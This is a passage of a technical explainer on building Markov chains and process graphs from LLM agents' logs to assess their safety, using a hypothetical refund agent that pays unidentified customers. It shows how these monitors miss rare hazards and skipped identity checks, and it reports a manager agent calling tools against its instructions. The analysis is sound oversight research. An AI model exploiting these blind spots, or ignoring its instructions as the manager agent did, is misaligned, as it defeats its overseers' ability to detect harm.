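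Muškardin and colleagues reduced the number of runs considerably. They learn stochastic Mealy machines, which attach random outputs to transitions instead of states and often need fewer states. The larger gridworld, for example, has 72 states as a decision process and 42 as a stochastic Mealy machine. The errors below are average differences between probabilities that a model checker or simulation calculated from the learned model and from the true one:

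| Benchmark | Runs, Tappler and colleagues | Error | Runs, Muškardin and colleagues | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gridworld | 391,530 | 0.011 | 44,954 | 0.017 |
| MQTT (messaging protocol) | 300,500 | 0.015 | 39,904 | 0.015 |
| TCP (internet protocol) | 279,423 | 0.004 | 54,514 | 0.005 |
| Bluetooth device | 317,446 | 0.016 | 35,605 | 0.011 |
| Slot machine | 1,567,487 | 0.015 | 622,285 | 0.011 |

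Part of the saving came from the earlier stopping rule and better sampling. The type of model also mattered, but neither type always needed fewer runs. For one random ten-state machine, learning it as a stochastic Mealy machine took about 19,000 runs and learning it as a decision process took 398,000. On the slot machine, the improved algorithm needed fewer runs to learn a decision process than a stochastic Mealy machine.

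These query counts are practical for an agent in a simulated environment. At the earlier rate of one conversation per second, the Bluetooth example would take about ten hours and the slot machine about a week. By the earlier calculation, estimating every table entry to within one percentage point would have taken months. An average error of 0.01 to 0.02 is small for most engineering purposes, but it is about as large as the refund agent's 2% hazard.

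A learned model with a small average error can also be completely wrong about one property. Tappler and colleagues tried their algorithm on a protocol in which two processes toss coins until they agree on a result. With the least favourable sequence of inputs, there is a 0.107 probability that the first process finishes with heads and the second with tails. In all ten repetitions, this probability was zero in the learned model.

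This happened because the learner never reached many of the protocol's states. The true model has 272 states, while the learned models had 164 on average. Even the inputs most likely to cause the disagreement do so within 40 steps with a probability of only 0.0017, and the learner's test runs were short and not designed to provoke it. A model checker can calculate the worst case only over the states in the model. An assessor who relied on this model would have declared the failure impossible, although an adversary could cause it about one time in nine.

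### What carries over to agents

The methods that read probabilities apply in principle to any language model. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, a 2024 workshop paper cited by Carrasco and colleagues, applied this approach to large language models with constrained output. Weiss and colleagues note that their algorithm can also handle transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but that transformers are not analogous to PDFAs in the way recurrent networks are.

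Language model agents add two obstacles. Companies that sell access to the models often reveal the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, or of none. An assessor with the model's weights can see every token's probability, but can't read an action's probability directly from the model if the agent reasons in text before it acts. The assessor would have to sum the action's probability after every possible reasoning text, weighted by how likely the model is to write that text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 500 tokens.

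The assessor can sample some reasoning texts and average the probability of payment after each one. This helps if the agent is still undecided when it finishes reasoning. If it has already chosen by then, the probability will be close to one after 2% of the texts and close to zero after the rest, so averaging takes about as many samples as counting payments.

Sampling methods avoid both obstacles, so they are the better starting point for agents. Their weakness is that they assume the visible input and output determine the next state. Suppose the agent refuses two customers with the same words, but in its private reasoning describes one as probably honest and the other as a likely fraudster. If the harness keeps that reasoning in the context, the agent may treat their next requests differently, even though the learner has recorded identical histories. Muškardin and colleagues expect that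 their algorithm could approximate systems with hidden states of this kind, but that doing so would take substantial resources.

The benchmarks did not test this, because each was a simulation of a known finite-state machine that satisfied the assumption. Even the protocol models were deterministic machines from earlier studies, to which the researchers had added random crashes. An agent may not have a finite-state description at all. The researchers could also calculate the errors in the table because they knew the true machines, whereas someone assessing an agent can only compare the learned machine's predictions with new runs.

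An assessor who wants only one number, such as how often a typical unidentified customer gets a refund, can estimate it from the 1,300 or so conversations calculated earlier, without learning a machine. Learning a decision process is worth the tens of thousands of runs when the assessor wants to know which sequence of requests makes a payment most likely, because a model checker can search the learned machine for that sequence without further conversations.

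## Building a machine from recorded runs

A company whose agent is already in use may have tens of thousands of conversations in its logs. A passive learner can build a machine from these without running the agent again. Most passive learners work by state merging. They first treat every history in the logs as a separate state, then merge histories whose observed futures look alike.

### Why positive examples are not enough

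Logs provide only positive examples, and the proof of Gold's 1967 theorem shows why this matters. In Gold's setting, a learner receives the sequences that an unknown machine allows, one at a time and in any order, with each appearing eventually. The learner proposes a machine after each sequence, and succeeds if it settles on the right one after a finite number of wrong proposals.

Suppose the learner has to find out how many times in a row an agent can refuse a customer. The limit may be any number, or there may be no limit. An opponent who controls the order of the examples can make any learner fail. The opponent shows only runs with one refusal until the learner proposes "at most one", then adds runs with two refusals until it proposes "at most two", and so on. If the learner never makes one of these proposals, it fails to identify the machine with that limit. If it makes all of them,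 the opponent eventually shows runs with every number of refusals. These are exactly the runs of the machine without a limit, but the learner never settles on that machine because it keeps changing its proposal.

The opponent's trick works only because it can hold back longer runs as long as it needs to. If runs come independently from a fixed distribution, longer runs appear at a steady rate, so their absence is evidence of a limit. In the random refund agent, 34% of unidentified customers (0.7³) are refused and ask again at least three times. A hundred conversations without such a customer would be almost conclusive.

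Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016) prove in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective* that probabilities make it possible to learn from positive examples. Suppose a finite deterministic probabilistic machine generates the runs, and each run stops with a constant probability at each step. Then, with probability one, their learner finds the right structure after some number of runs and keeps it from then on.

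This way around Gold's theorem is only partial, because nothing indicates when the learner has reached that point. For a decision process, the proof also assumes that inputs are chosen uniformly at random, but customers do not choose them that way. An assessor with ordinary logs can avoid this assumption by learning a Markov chain, but the chain then describes the combined behavior of the agent and those particular customers.

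### Alergia

The learner in that proof is a version of Alergia, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994. It works as follows:

1. Alergia arranges the runs in a prefix tree. Each node stands for one history, and each branch carries the number of runs that took it.
2. It makes the root the first confirmed state and the root's children the first candidates.
3. It compares a candidate with each confirmed state. The two are compatible if they have the same label, if a statistical test finds no difference between their next-symbol frequencies, and if the same holds for every pair of nodes that the same symbols lead to, all the way down the tree.
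4. If it finds a compatible state, it redirects the branch that led to the candidate to that state. It then folds the candidate's subtree into the state's own subtree, adding up the counts. Otherwise the candidate becomes a confirmed state and its children become candidates.
5. When no candidates remain, it divides each count by the total leaving the state, which turns the counts into probabilities.

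Suppose the logs of the random refund agent contain 1,000 unidentified customers. After the first request, the agent refuses 980, of whom 700 ask again and 280 identify themselves, and pays the other 20. Of the 700 second requests, 490 lead to a third, 196 to identification and 14 to a payment. The shares are 70%, 28% and 2% after both requests, so Alergia merges the second request with the first. The branch between them becomes a loop, and the deeper levels of the tree fold into the same state. This gives the three-state Markov chain described at the start. Alergia has inferred from the logs alone that the number of earlier refusals doesn't affect what happens next.

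Alergia can also keep two states with the same label separate when their futures differ, whereas a directly-follows graph has only one node per activity.

Mao and colleagues run every test on the counts in the original tree, although the merged counts would be larger. They do this because the test's guarantee requires independent draws, and pooling two samples that have passed a similarity test breaks that independence. In the worst case, the running time grows with the cube of the tree's size, but in their experiments it grew only in proportion to the amount of data.

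### How a dangerous state disappears

Alergia uses the Hoeffding test from the previous section. Two nodes with n₁ and n₂ visits pass if the observed frequencies of each next symbol differ by less than

√(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

For example, a refund agent might never pay an unidentified customer who makes a calm first request, but pay 20% of the time when the customer repeats the request. Suppose the logs contain 100 visits to each situation, with no payments in the first and 20 in the second, a difference of 0.20 in the payment rate. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 1.358 × 0.2, or about 0.27, so Alergia merges the dangerous situation with the harmless one. The merged state pays in 20 of 200 visits, so the machine shows a 10% payment rate in both situations instead of 0% after a calm request and 20% after a repeated one.

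The threshold drops below 0.20 with about 185 visits to each situation. This doesn't guarantee that the situations will be kept apart, because the observed share of payments will fall below 20% about half the time. A 95% chance of keeping them apart requires about 285 visits to each.

The dilution is worse when the dangerous situation is rare. With 1,000 calm requests and 40 repeated ones, eight of which the agent paid, the threshold is 0.26 and Alergia again merges the two states. In the merged state, the agent pays on 8 of 1,040 visits, or 0.8%. A customer who makes one calm request and repeats it up to five times has a 67% chance of an improper payment, but the machine gives 4.5%. The machine still gives the right total number of payments for the customers in the logs, so comparing totals would not reveal the error.

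The assessor can make Alergia less willing to merge by choosing a larger α:

| α | Threshold with 100 visits each | Visits to each needed to separate 0% from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 185 |
| 0.000001 | 0.54 | 726 |

However, the strongest version of the convergence proof requires α to shrink faster than 1/N², where N is the number of runs, so with 1,000 runs α would have to be below one in a million. Mao and colleagues warn that such small values can make the learned machine much too simple when data are limited. They tested this on a simulated slot machine with 103 states, using a million recorded symbols. The learned machine had 133 states with α = 0.5 and 80 with α = 0.01. The larger machine's average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about a third of the smaller one's (0.0048 against 0.013). They conclude that a machine somewhat larger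 than the true one tends to be more accurate. A large α is also preferable for safety, because wrongly merging two distinct states does more harm than keeping an extra one.

When the counts are very small, the test cannot tell two histories apart at any reasonable α. With α = 0.05, two histories with seven visits each always pass the test, even if the agent refused every time after one and paid every time after the other.

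### Hazards that no run contains

Merging can hide hazards, but it can also reveal a hazard that counting improper payments directly in the logs would miss, because the machine joins pieces of different runs. Suppose no recorded customer was refused four times and then paid. Counting gives this sequence a probability of zero. The three-state chain gives it 0.7⁴ × 0.02, or about 0.5%, which is correct for the random refund agent.

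Mao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 61 properties of the slot machine. With 40,000 recorded symbols, direct counting wrongly gave nine properties a probability of exactly zero or one, while the learned machine made no such error. For the six properties with true probabilities between 0.002 and 0.03, counting tended to return zero, while the learned machines came close to the true values.

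The learned machines also made the opposite error. They gave probabilities of 0.1% to 1% to some events that were impossible in the slot machine. In a larger version with 161 states, one outcome that a player could guarantee received a probability between 95% and 99%. From 320,000 symbols, both approaches estimated that a player could make the game last at least nine steps with a probability above 90%, when the true value was 50%. So a hazard that appears only in the learned machine is a reason to try that sequence on the agent in a test environment, but it is not yet a finding about the agent.

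A learned model that is accurate on one property may be inaccurate on another. Mao and colleagues prove that the model's probability for each property converges to the true value, but the number of runs needed varies by property. Their example is a fair coin that is very slightly biased in the learned model, with, say, a 51% chance of heads. The model predicts the next toss almost perfectly. But under the model, a long enough series of tosses is nearly certain to contain at least 50.5% heads, which is nearly impossible with the real coin. A small error in an agent's chain can grow in the same way when a property depends on thousands of steps.

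### States that are hard to tell apart

More data eventually separates any two states that differ, but the amount needed depends on how they differ. Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, use a measure called distinguishability, μ. For two states, μ is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one complete continuation. For a whole machine, it is the smallest such value over all pairs of states. Known algorithms can learn PDFAs to any desired accuracy in time polynomial in the number of states, the expected length of the runs and 1/μ, among other quantities, but μ can be tiny even in a small machine.

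For example, an agent might record 20 yes-or-no details about each customer, such as whether the customer wrote in the morning or mentioned an order number. It pays if an odd number of the details on a secret list apply. A machine with 42 states can follow this rule by using two parallel tracks, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far", and changing track whenever a detail on the list applies. If every combination of details is equally common, every complete continuation from the beginning of either track has a probability of at most about one in 500,000, so μ is no larger than that.

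Alergia would fail on this agent. There are about a million combinations of details, so in 10,000 runs almost every combination occurs once or never. The two tracks look the same until the last step, where the counts are too low for the test to detect a difference. Alergia would merge the tracks and return a machine that seems to pay at random half the time.

This failure comes from the method, since a program that solves linear equations could work out the secret list from a few dozen runs. Balle and colleagues prove that the same weakness affects a broad class of learners that find states by comparing the distributions of what follows. The number of comparisons these learners need grows almost as fast as 1/μ, unless each comparison uses an unreasonable amount of data.

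If the agent sometimes breaks its rule at random, solving equations no longer works either. Finding the secret list then becomes the noisy parity problem, which has no known efficient algorithm. In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) showed that if noisy parity is hard, no efficient algorithm can learn all small probabilistic automata, even with an alphabet of two symbols. They built the two-track machine with noise in its last step. A learner that could estimate the probabilities of this machine's sequences well enough could take any combination of details, check whether "pay" or "refuse" was the more probable ending, and so solve noisy parity.

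The obstacle is computing time. Balle and colleagues cite an earlier result that a moderate number of runs contains enough information if the learner has unlimited time to analyse them. The theorem of Kearns and colleagues leaves open whether a learner could efficiently build a machine that generates realistic runs but cannot calculate their probabilities. The theorem assumes that noisy parity is hard to learn. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) still describes this as a foundational assumption in cryptography.

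These are worst-case results, and an ordinary customer-service agent is unlikely to pay according to whether a count is odd. But they rule out a general guarantee that a learner will find every state in a reasonable time. They also show that a learner may merge two states because they differ in a combination of many details that each look irrelevant alone.

### ATLAS: a machine from twenty runs

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied Alergia to a language model agent for penetration testing, in which a tester finds a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and attacked 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. It made 20 attempts on each, with at most 20 turns per attempt.

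The same language model turned the recorded commands and outputs into symbols. It proposed categories for the agent's actions and observations, merged categories with similar meanings, and then gave every step one action label and one observation label. The program added "success" or "fail" to the last step of each run, and Alergia learned one Markov chain per virtual machine. The choice of symbols can distort a model, which is a separate problem.

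In the introductory example, the chain showed that once the agent had found the weakness it needed, it used it immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the other 70%. An analyst can use these figures to see where the agent wastes steps.

The chains for two of the virtual machines had 57 and 41 states, too many to grasp quickly, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced each to seven. For the first, they kept only the shortest paths to success. For the second, they kept the most probable transitions out of each state, removed states that could no longer reach success, and collapsed each group of states that the agent could cycle among into a single state. They caution that collapsing can hide important steps. In their example, reading a certain file was important for success, but that step was collapsed into a group of 11 states that mostly represented exploration.

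Another drawback for a safety assessor is that the reduction keeps only the most probable transitions, so rare behaviour such as the refund agent's 2% hazard would be among the first it removes. An assessor would do better to apply the path method with the hazard, rather than success, as the target.

The small number of runs also limits the full chains. A run passes through each node of a prefix tree at most once, so no node can have more than 20 visits. With α = 0.05, even two nodes with 20 visits each would pass the test unless their frequencies differed by more than 61 percentage points. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present the discovery of hidden states as an advantage of automata learning over methods that treat each observation as a state. With so few runs, however, most of the states are probably separate because of their labels, since Alergia never merges nodes whose labels differ.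 Twenty runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state in the chain with 57 states, so its transition probabilities are rough estimates.

### What successful transfer shows

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether the chains contained useful knowledge by giving hints from them to two much smaller language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They tried four kinds of hint:

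- For "common path", a program read the most common steps to success off the chain.
- For "minimal", a larger language model turned a summary of the chain and the executed commands into a strategy of two or three steps.
- For "guided", the larger model wrote a longer guide.
- For "dynamic", a program followed the chain during the attack and suggested one step at a time. The small model classified each result, so that the program knew which state came next.

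Each small model made five attempts on each of the 12 virtual machines with every kind of hint:

| Hints | 8-billion model: successes in 60 runs | 14-billion model: successes in 60 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 (5.0%) | 1 (1.7%) |
| Common path | 1 (1.7%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Minimal | 5 (8.3%) | 7 (11.7%) |
| Guided | 5 (8.3%) | 13 (21.7%) |
| Dynamic | 17 (28.3%) | 23 (38.3%) |

With dynamic hints, the larger model's success rate rose from 1.7% to 38.3%, and the model succeeded at least once on six of the 12 virtual machines. This increase is too large to plausibly be due to chance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute it to the program keeping track of the model's place in a multi-step plan, which small models struggle to do themselves. The smaller model's drop from three successes to one with "common path" could easily be due to chance.

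The result is good evidence that the chains, together with the material stored alongside them, preserve routes that work, but much weaker evidence that the chains accurately represent the original agent. A route can work even if the chain gives it the wrong probability, and a successful route reflects the virtual machine's weaknesses at least as much as the agent's habits. A chain that omitted every rare action of the original agent could have produced the same scores.

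The experiment also does not isolate the contribution of automata learning. ATLAS stores the concrete commands that the original agent often used for each category of action, and its dynamic mode adds protection against repetition and dead ends. The only comparison was with small models that had no help, so some of the gain might have come from these additions, or might have been achieved with a plain summary of the successful runs. A direct test of faithfulness would set aside some of the original agent's runs and check whether the chain predicts how often each step occurs in them.

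### Learning only the required steps

With very few runs, a learning algorithm can skip estimating probabilities and identify only the steps that every successful run must contain. Sharma and colleagues use this method, which needs two to ten successful runs. They built a model of a code-editing task from three runs.

One method records the screen after each action and then identifies which screens from different runs show the same state. Simple image comparisons are enough for the clear cases, and a language model that can read images compares the rest, ignoring differences such as a changed clock. The merged runs form a graph that can branch and rejoin. In this graph, one state dominates another if every path from the start to the second passes through the first. The states that dominate successful endings are the required steps. A loading screen that appears in only some runs isn't required,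 because another path skips it.

A new run normally passes if it contains all the required states in the right order and ends in the right final state. The method correctly classified all 25 test runs: 11 successful runs, 11 that failed because of a fault in the software and three that failed because of the agent's own mistakes. The agent's own reports caught only 60% of what they should have. The method was less reliable at explaining failures, correctly attributing eight of the 11 software faults and one of the three agent mistakes.

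All 14 failures were detected, but by the bound for clean tests, the miss rate could still be as high as about 19%. Even this bound assumes that the failures were independent, but all 11 software faults came from the same missing extension.

With three example runs, the method can also mistake a common step for a required one. If an optional step occurs in 80% of correct runs, there is a 51% chance that all three examples contain it, and the method will then reject the 20% of correct runs that lack it. With ten examples, the chance falls to 11%.

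The method's more serious weakness for safety is that it allows any number of extra steps between the required ones. An agent that checked a customer's identification, sent the customer's details to a stranger and then paid the refund would pass. A Markov chain learned from the same runs would give the extra step a probability of zero, but with so few runs it would also give many harmless steps a probability of zero.

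## Process mining of agent logs

Alergia uses statistical tests to decide which histories share a state. Process mining usually starts with a simpler rule that treats the last recorded step as the state. Companies use process mining to learn from their records how work such as paying invoices or treating patients is actually done, and researchers have begun to apply it to agents.

### From event log to graph

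Process mining starts from an event log. Each event has a case (the piece of work it belongs to), an activity and a time. For an agent, each run is a case, and each message or tool call is an event. Sorting a case's events by time gives its trace. The log is then a collection of traces, with a count of how often each occurs, as van der Aalst explains in *Foundations of Process Discovery*.

Process discovery means building a model from such a log. The simplest model is the directly-follows graph, which has one node per activity and an arrow from one activity to another wherever the second came right after the first in some run. Each arrow is labelled with a count. *Mind the Gap* (2025) notes that organisations often prefer these graphs to more expressive models because analysts can read them without training.

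Suppose the refund agent has one tool that checks a customer's identity and another that looks up the order. It always uses both before it pays, but not always in the same order:

| Runs | Trace |
|---|---|
| 500 | request, check identity, look up order, pay |
| 500 | request, look up order, check identity, pay |

Every customer in this log passed the identity check, but the graph contains an unsafe path that skips it. The arrow from "request" to "look up order" comes from the second trace, and the arrow from "look up order" to "pay" comes from the first. Together they form the path request, look up order, pay, which is a refund without identification.

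The same graph can also hide a real hazard. Here is the log of a much worse agent:

| Runs | Trace |
|---|---|
| 500 | request, check identity, look up order, check identity, pay |
| 500 | request, look up order, pay |

This agent pays half of its customers without checking their identity. Every arrow still has the same count as before, so the two logs produce the same graph, and no analysis of the graph can tell the agents apart. If the graph is treated as a Markov chain, the probability of an unchecked payment is 25%, because half of the requests lead straight to a look-up and half of the look-ups lead straight to a payment. The true shares are 0% for the first agent and 50% for the second. The graph records only which step directly follows which, but whether the identity check came before the payment depends on steps further apart.

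### Petri nets, fitness and precision

A Petri net can describe steps that may happen in any order. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for activities. An activity can occur only when each of its input places holds a token. It then removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. In a net for the first refund log, the request puts one token in a place for the identity check and one in a place for the look-up. Each tool moves its token to an output place, and the payment can occur only when both output places hold a token. This net allows only the two traces in the log.

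Researchers compare models mainly by fitness, the share of observed behaviour that the model allows, and precision, the share of allowed behaviour that was observed. Van der Aalst adds simplicity and generalisation (how well the model fits new cases), and notes that there is less agreement on how to measure precision and generalisation than on how to measure fitness. The directly-follows graph of the first refund log has perfect fitness but low precision, because its loop between the two tools allows infinitely many traces.

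High fitness alone does not make a model informative. The "flower model", for example, has a single state, and every activity loops back to it like a petal. It has perfect fitness for any log that uses the same activities, because it allows them in any order. A flower model of the refund agent would allow a payment at any point.

Standard discovery algorithms come close to this on agent logs. Cho and colleagues tried three of them on ten collections of runs. The Inductive Miner reached a fitness of about 1.00 on every collection, but its precision was between 0.10 and 0.46. The Heuristic Miner had a precision of 0.20 to 0.80, highest on the most tightly constrained task. The older Alpha Miner mostly failed to reproduce the runs, with a fitness between 0.05 and 0.63.

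Conformance checking compares recorded traces with a model and reports where they differ. The model can come from a log or from written rules. For safety, rules are the better choice, since a model discovered from the second refund log would include its improper payments as normal behavior. *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts this method to agents that use tools. Its framework checks the order and arguments of tool calls against a written specification, either during or after a run. A rule that "check identity" must come before "pay" would flag all 500 bad runs in the second log without a learned state machine.

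### Known pitfalls of directly-follows graphs

More than 30 commercial process-mining products existed in 2019, and all started from directly-follows graphs. *A practitioner's guide to process mining* (van der Aalst, 2019) warns that users easily misread these graphs.

One pitfall is that the graph can show loops that the process doesn't have. Van der Aalst simulated 10,000 cases of a process in which a customer's payment and the confirmation of the request ran in parallel. Each happened once per case, but either could come first, so the graph showed a loop between them. The order of the process's seven activities varied so much that the graph had almost every possible arrow.

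Users hide rare activities and arrows to make such a graph readable, but this creates gaps they cannot see. In another of van der Aalst's examples, half of 1,000 cases go from a through b to c with a day between steps, and the other half go straight from a to c in ten days. If the user hides b, the graph should show that c follows a in all 1,000 cases, after six days on average. Most commercial products show 500 cases and ten days, because they delete b from the drawing without recalculating the counts and times.

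Even correct filtering can hide unsafe behavior from a safety assessor. If an agent pays 20 of 1,000 unidentified customers, hiding all arrows with counts below 50 removes those payments from the diagram. Van der Aalst notes that cases outside the mainstream are likely to cause most compliance problems.

The times on the arrows can mislead too, because they cover only the cases in which one step directly followed the other. In the simulated process, confirmation came an average of 3.5 days after the request. Two leading products showed 1.5 days because they counted only 2,530 of the 10,000 cases.

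### Variation between runs of the same agent

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) uses the term "agent log mining" for extracting patterns from agents' records to find abnormal behaviour, diagnose failures or assess trustworthiness. Such work can reveal differences that a check of final answers misses. *AgentLTL* gives the example of an agent that received the same question about code twice and gave identical final answers, but took different steps to reach them.

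In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David (2025) studied this variation by running one program 290 times on the same input, the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4/5. The program had three agents. One split up expressions, one calculated with tools, and a manager delegated the work. The researchers labelled each event with the agent and the tool, then applied process discovery to the log.

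The resulting graphs showed two kinds of unintended behaviour. The manager was instructed to delegate and not to call tools, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself. The calculating agent sometimes used a tool for evaluating parentheses because the language model had added parentheses to the formula, which had none. The first behaviour was visible only because the labels included the agent as well as the tool. Otherwise, a multiplication by the manager would have looked the same as one by the calculating agent.

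Fournier and colleagues also wanted to know which branches in the graph the developer had intended. They gave a language model the program's instructions and a description of one branch. The model found an instruction that accounted for part of the branch, but nothing that explained why control passed back and forth between two agents. The developer could stop the manager from calculating by giving it an explicitly empty list of tools.

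With 290 runs, Fournier and colleagues had a 95% chance of seeing any branch that occurs in at least about 1% of runs. They use the normal approximation to decide how many runs they need to estimate a branch's frequency, but this method is easy to misuse for rare hazards. With their example margin of five percentage points, a branch that occurs in 2% of runs requires only 30 runs, but the estimate is then compatible with any rate from zero to 7%.

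Events in conversations are free text instead of tool calls, so the system in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model read all the recorded sessions and write a shared list of activities. The model then labels every turn with one agent activity and one user action, and the labelled turns form the graph.

### One state per last activity

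Cho and colleagues worked with far more varied data. Their twelve collections contain between 184 and 8,337 runs each and cover coding, web browsing, desktop and mobile software, customer service and teams of agents. Their method has three steps:

1. It arranges the symbol sequences in a prefix tree, as Alergia does.
2. It merges all nodes that the same activity leads to. An alphabet of k activities therefore always gives k + 1 states, one for each activity and one for the start.
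3. It deletes every transition that occurred exactly once in the whole log, unless it was the only way out of its state.

The third step removes noise, but it would also remove an improper payment that the agent made only once in thousands of runs.

In a June 2026 article, Cho and colleagues described the machine they inferred as the smallest automaton that reproduces the observed behaviour. In the latest version of their paper, they do not make that claim and call the machine a directly-follows graph made deterministic. Two histories share a state in this machine whenever they end with the same step, whatever happens next, whereas in the smallest automaton they would share a state only if the same continuations were possible after both.

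The table shows the nine collections for which Cho and colleagues tried to predict failure. The other three machines have seven to nine states and a fitness of 1.000.

| Collection | Runs | States | Fitness on held-out runs | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1,824 | 43 | 1.000 | 0.941 |
| WebArena (web) | 8,337 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.903 |
| ATBench (safety) | 1,000 | 15 | 1.000 | 0.894 |
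| AgentNet (desktop) | 5,000 | 25 | 1.000 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 800 | 18 | 1.000 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2,000 | 25 | 0.999 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 1,824 | 19 | 1.000 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 2,166 | 27 | 0.997 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith (coding, synthetic) | 500 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.703 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

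### What the fitness figures mean

A fitness of at least 0.997 on held-out runs is weaker evidence of a faithful model than it sounds. A run replays perfectly as long as each pair of adjacent steps occurs somewhere in the training runs, and with at most 42 symbols the common pairs soon appear. The 2,000 SWE-agent runs followed 1,730 different routes, and a machine with 25 states replayed nearly all of the held-out runs. Fitness was still at least 0.999 when Cho and colleagues used alphabets of only two to four symbols, which record little more than whether the user, the agent or a tool produced a message.

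They also calculate how many runs the learner needs to find every transition. If the graph has r transitions and each appears in a run with probability at least p, then ln(r/δ)/p runs are enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ. For the 51 transitions of SWE-agent, with p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 690 runs. If a hazardous transition appears in only one run in 10,000, about 69,000 runs are needed. High fitness can't show that such a transition is absent, because a learned graph that omitted it would have almost the same average fitness.

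Cho and colleagues replayed artificial traces to show that their machines are not flower models. On the eight labelled collections of real runs, the machines rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs. This result is weaker than it seems, because a single unknown pair is enough for rejection. Even a machine that allowed half of all possible pairs would accept a random sequence of 30 steps about once in 500 million tries. The rejection rates also cannot be compared directly with the low precision of the standard miners, because Cho and colleagues calculated that precision with a different measure.

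Changing one step in a real run is a harder test:

| Change to the run | Changed runs that the machines rejected |
|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring steps | 93–100% |
| Insert a step | 90–100% |
| Replace a step | 77–100% |
| Delete a step | 61–98% |

The machines detected deletions least often, and a skipped safety check is a deletion. On the telecom collection, 39% of the runs with a missing step still replayed perfectly. The machine detects a missing b in a, b, c only if c never came directly after a in the log. In the first refund log, removing the identity check from either trace leaves the sequence request, look up order, pay, which the graph accepts. Cho and colleagues deleted steps at random, so the rate for safety checks could be higher or lower.

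The machines' next-step predictions show the same limit. Cho and colleagues measure them by cross-entropy, the average surprise per step in bits. Averaged over five collections, the machines reach 0.93 bits, compared with 2.44 for a predictor that uses only the frequency of each activity. But a bigram model, a table of how often each symbol follows each other symbol, matches the machines to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve collections, as expected when the state is simply the last symbol. The best predictor, which also used the last seven steps, reached 0.73 bits, so an agent's next step also depends on steps before the last one.

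### Predicting failure

Fitness predicts failure no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), because successful and failed runs both replay almost perfectly. The much higher scores in the table come from a classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on labelled runs. Its inputs include the number of visits, message length and share of errors for each state, and measures of how improbable the run's transitions were.

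The machine helps organise these measurements, but much of the signal is available without it. On SWE-agent, simple classifiers reached 0.813 with the measurements for each state and 0.793 with statistics of the symbol sequence alone, while run length alone gave 0.659.

In most of the collections, failure means that the agent didn't complete its task, whether or not it did harm. For example, a refund agent that pays an impostor does harm by completing the task the impostor set. ATBench is the only collection with safety labels, so its AUROC of 0.894 is the most relevant figure for an assessor. The average was 0.864 in repeated tests on different splits of the training runs.

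About half of the runs in ATBench are unsafe, but unsafe runs should be rare when an agent is in use. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is unsafe and that the risk scores of safe and unsafe runs follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.894, a threshold that catches 80% of the unsafe runs also flags about 18% of the safe ones. In 100,000 runs, the assessor would catch 80 of the 100 unsafe runs but also get almost 18,000 false alarms. The score could help to decide which runs a person reads first, but a person would still have to read them to tell which are unsafe.

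Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that raises an alarm during a run when the agent keeps returning to the same few states. On SWE-agent, the alarm came on average 32% of the way through a run. Of the runs the monitor flagged, 85.9% failed, and it flagged 95.5% of all failed runs. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of these two figures, was 0.904.

Because 84.3% of all SWE-agent runs fail, flagging every run would give an F1 score of 0.914, which is higher than the monitor's. The monitor's ranking of runs is more informative. A quarter of the way through, its risk scores had an AUROC of 0.66, clearly above chance. A stricter threshold also produced no false alarms, though it caught only 11.3% of failures. The monitor did worse on some other collections. On tau2-bench retail, the runs it flagged were slightly less likely to fail than the average run.

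### One machine for four language models

The three tau2-bench collections contain runs of GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same tasks. A single state machine built from all four models' runs replays each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues conclude that the harness appears to shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does, and that one machine could therefore monitor agents that use different models.

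The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because the machine was built using each model's runs. In a harder test, Cho and colleagues built the machine from one model's runs and replayed the other models' runs on it. Average fitness was 0.962 for airline, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telecom. The machines built from single models had 80–92% of their transitions in common.

The alternative explanation is that the summary is too coarse to tell the models apart. On tau2-bench, the graph of the successful runs is identical to the graph of the failed ones, so such graphs may well miss differences between language models too. Some of the shared structure is also trivial, since the result of a tool call follows the call whichever model made it. Cho and colleagues reply that one machine still fits all four models when they use finer symbols. Even those symbols leave out what the agent wrote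 and which arguments it passed to its tools.

The failure predictor provides a better test, because it uses frequencies and message content as well as the graph. Cho and colleagues trained it on one model's runs and applied it to the same model or to another:

| Collection | AUROC, same model | AUROC, other models |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 |
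| Average | 0.877 | 0.786 |

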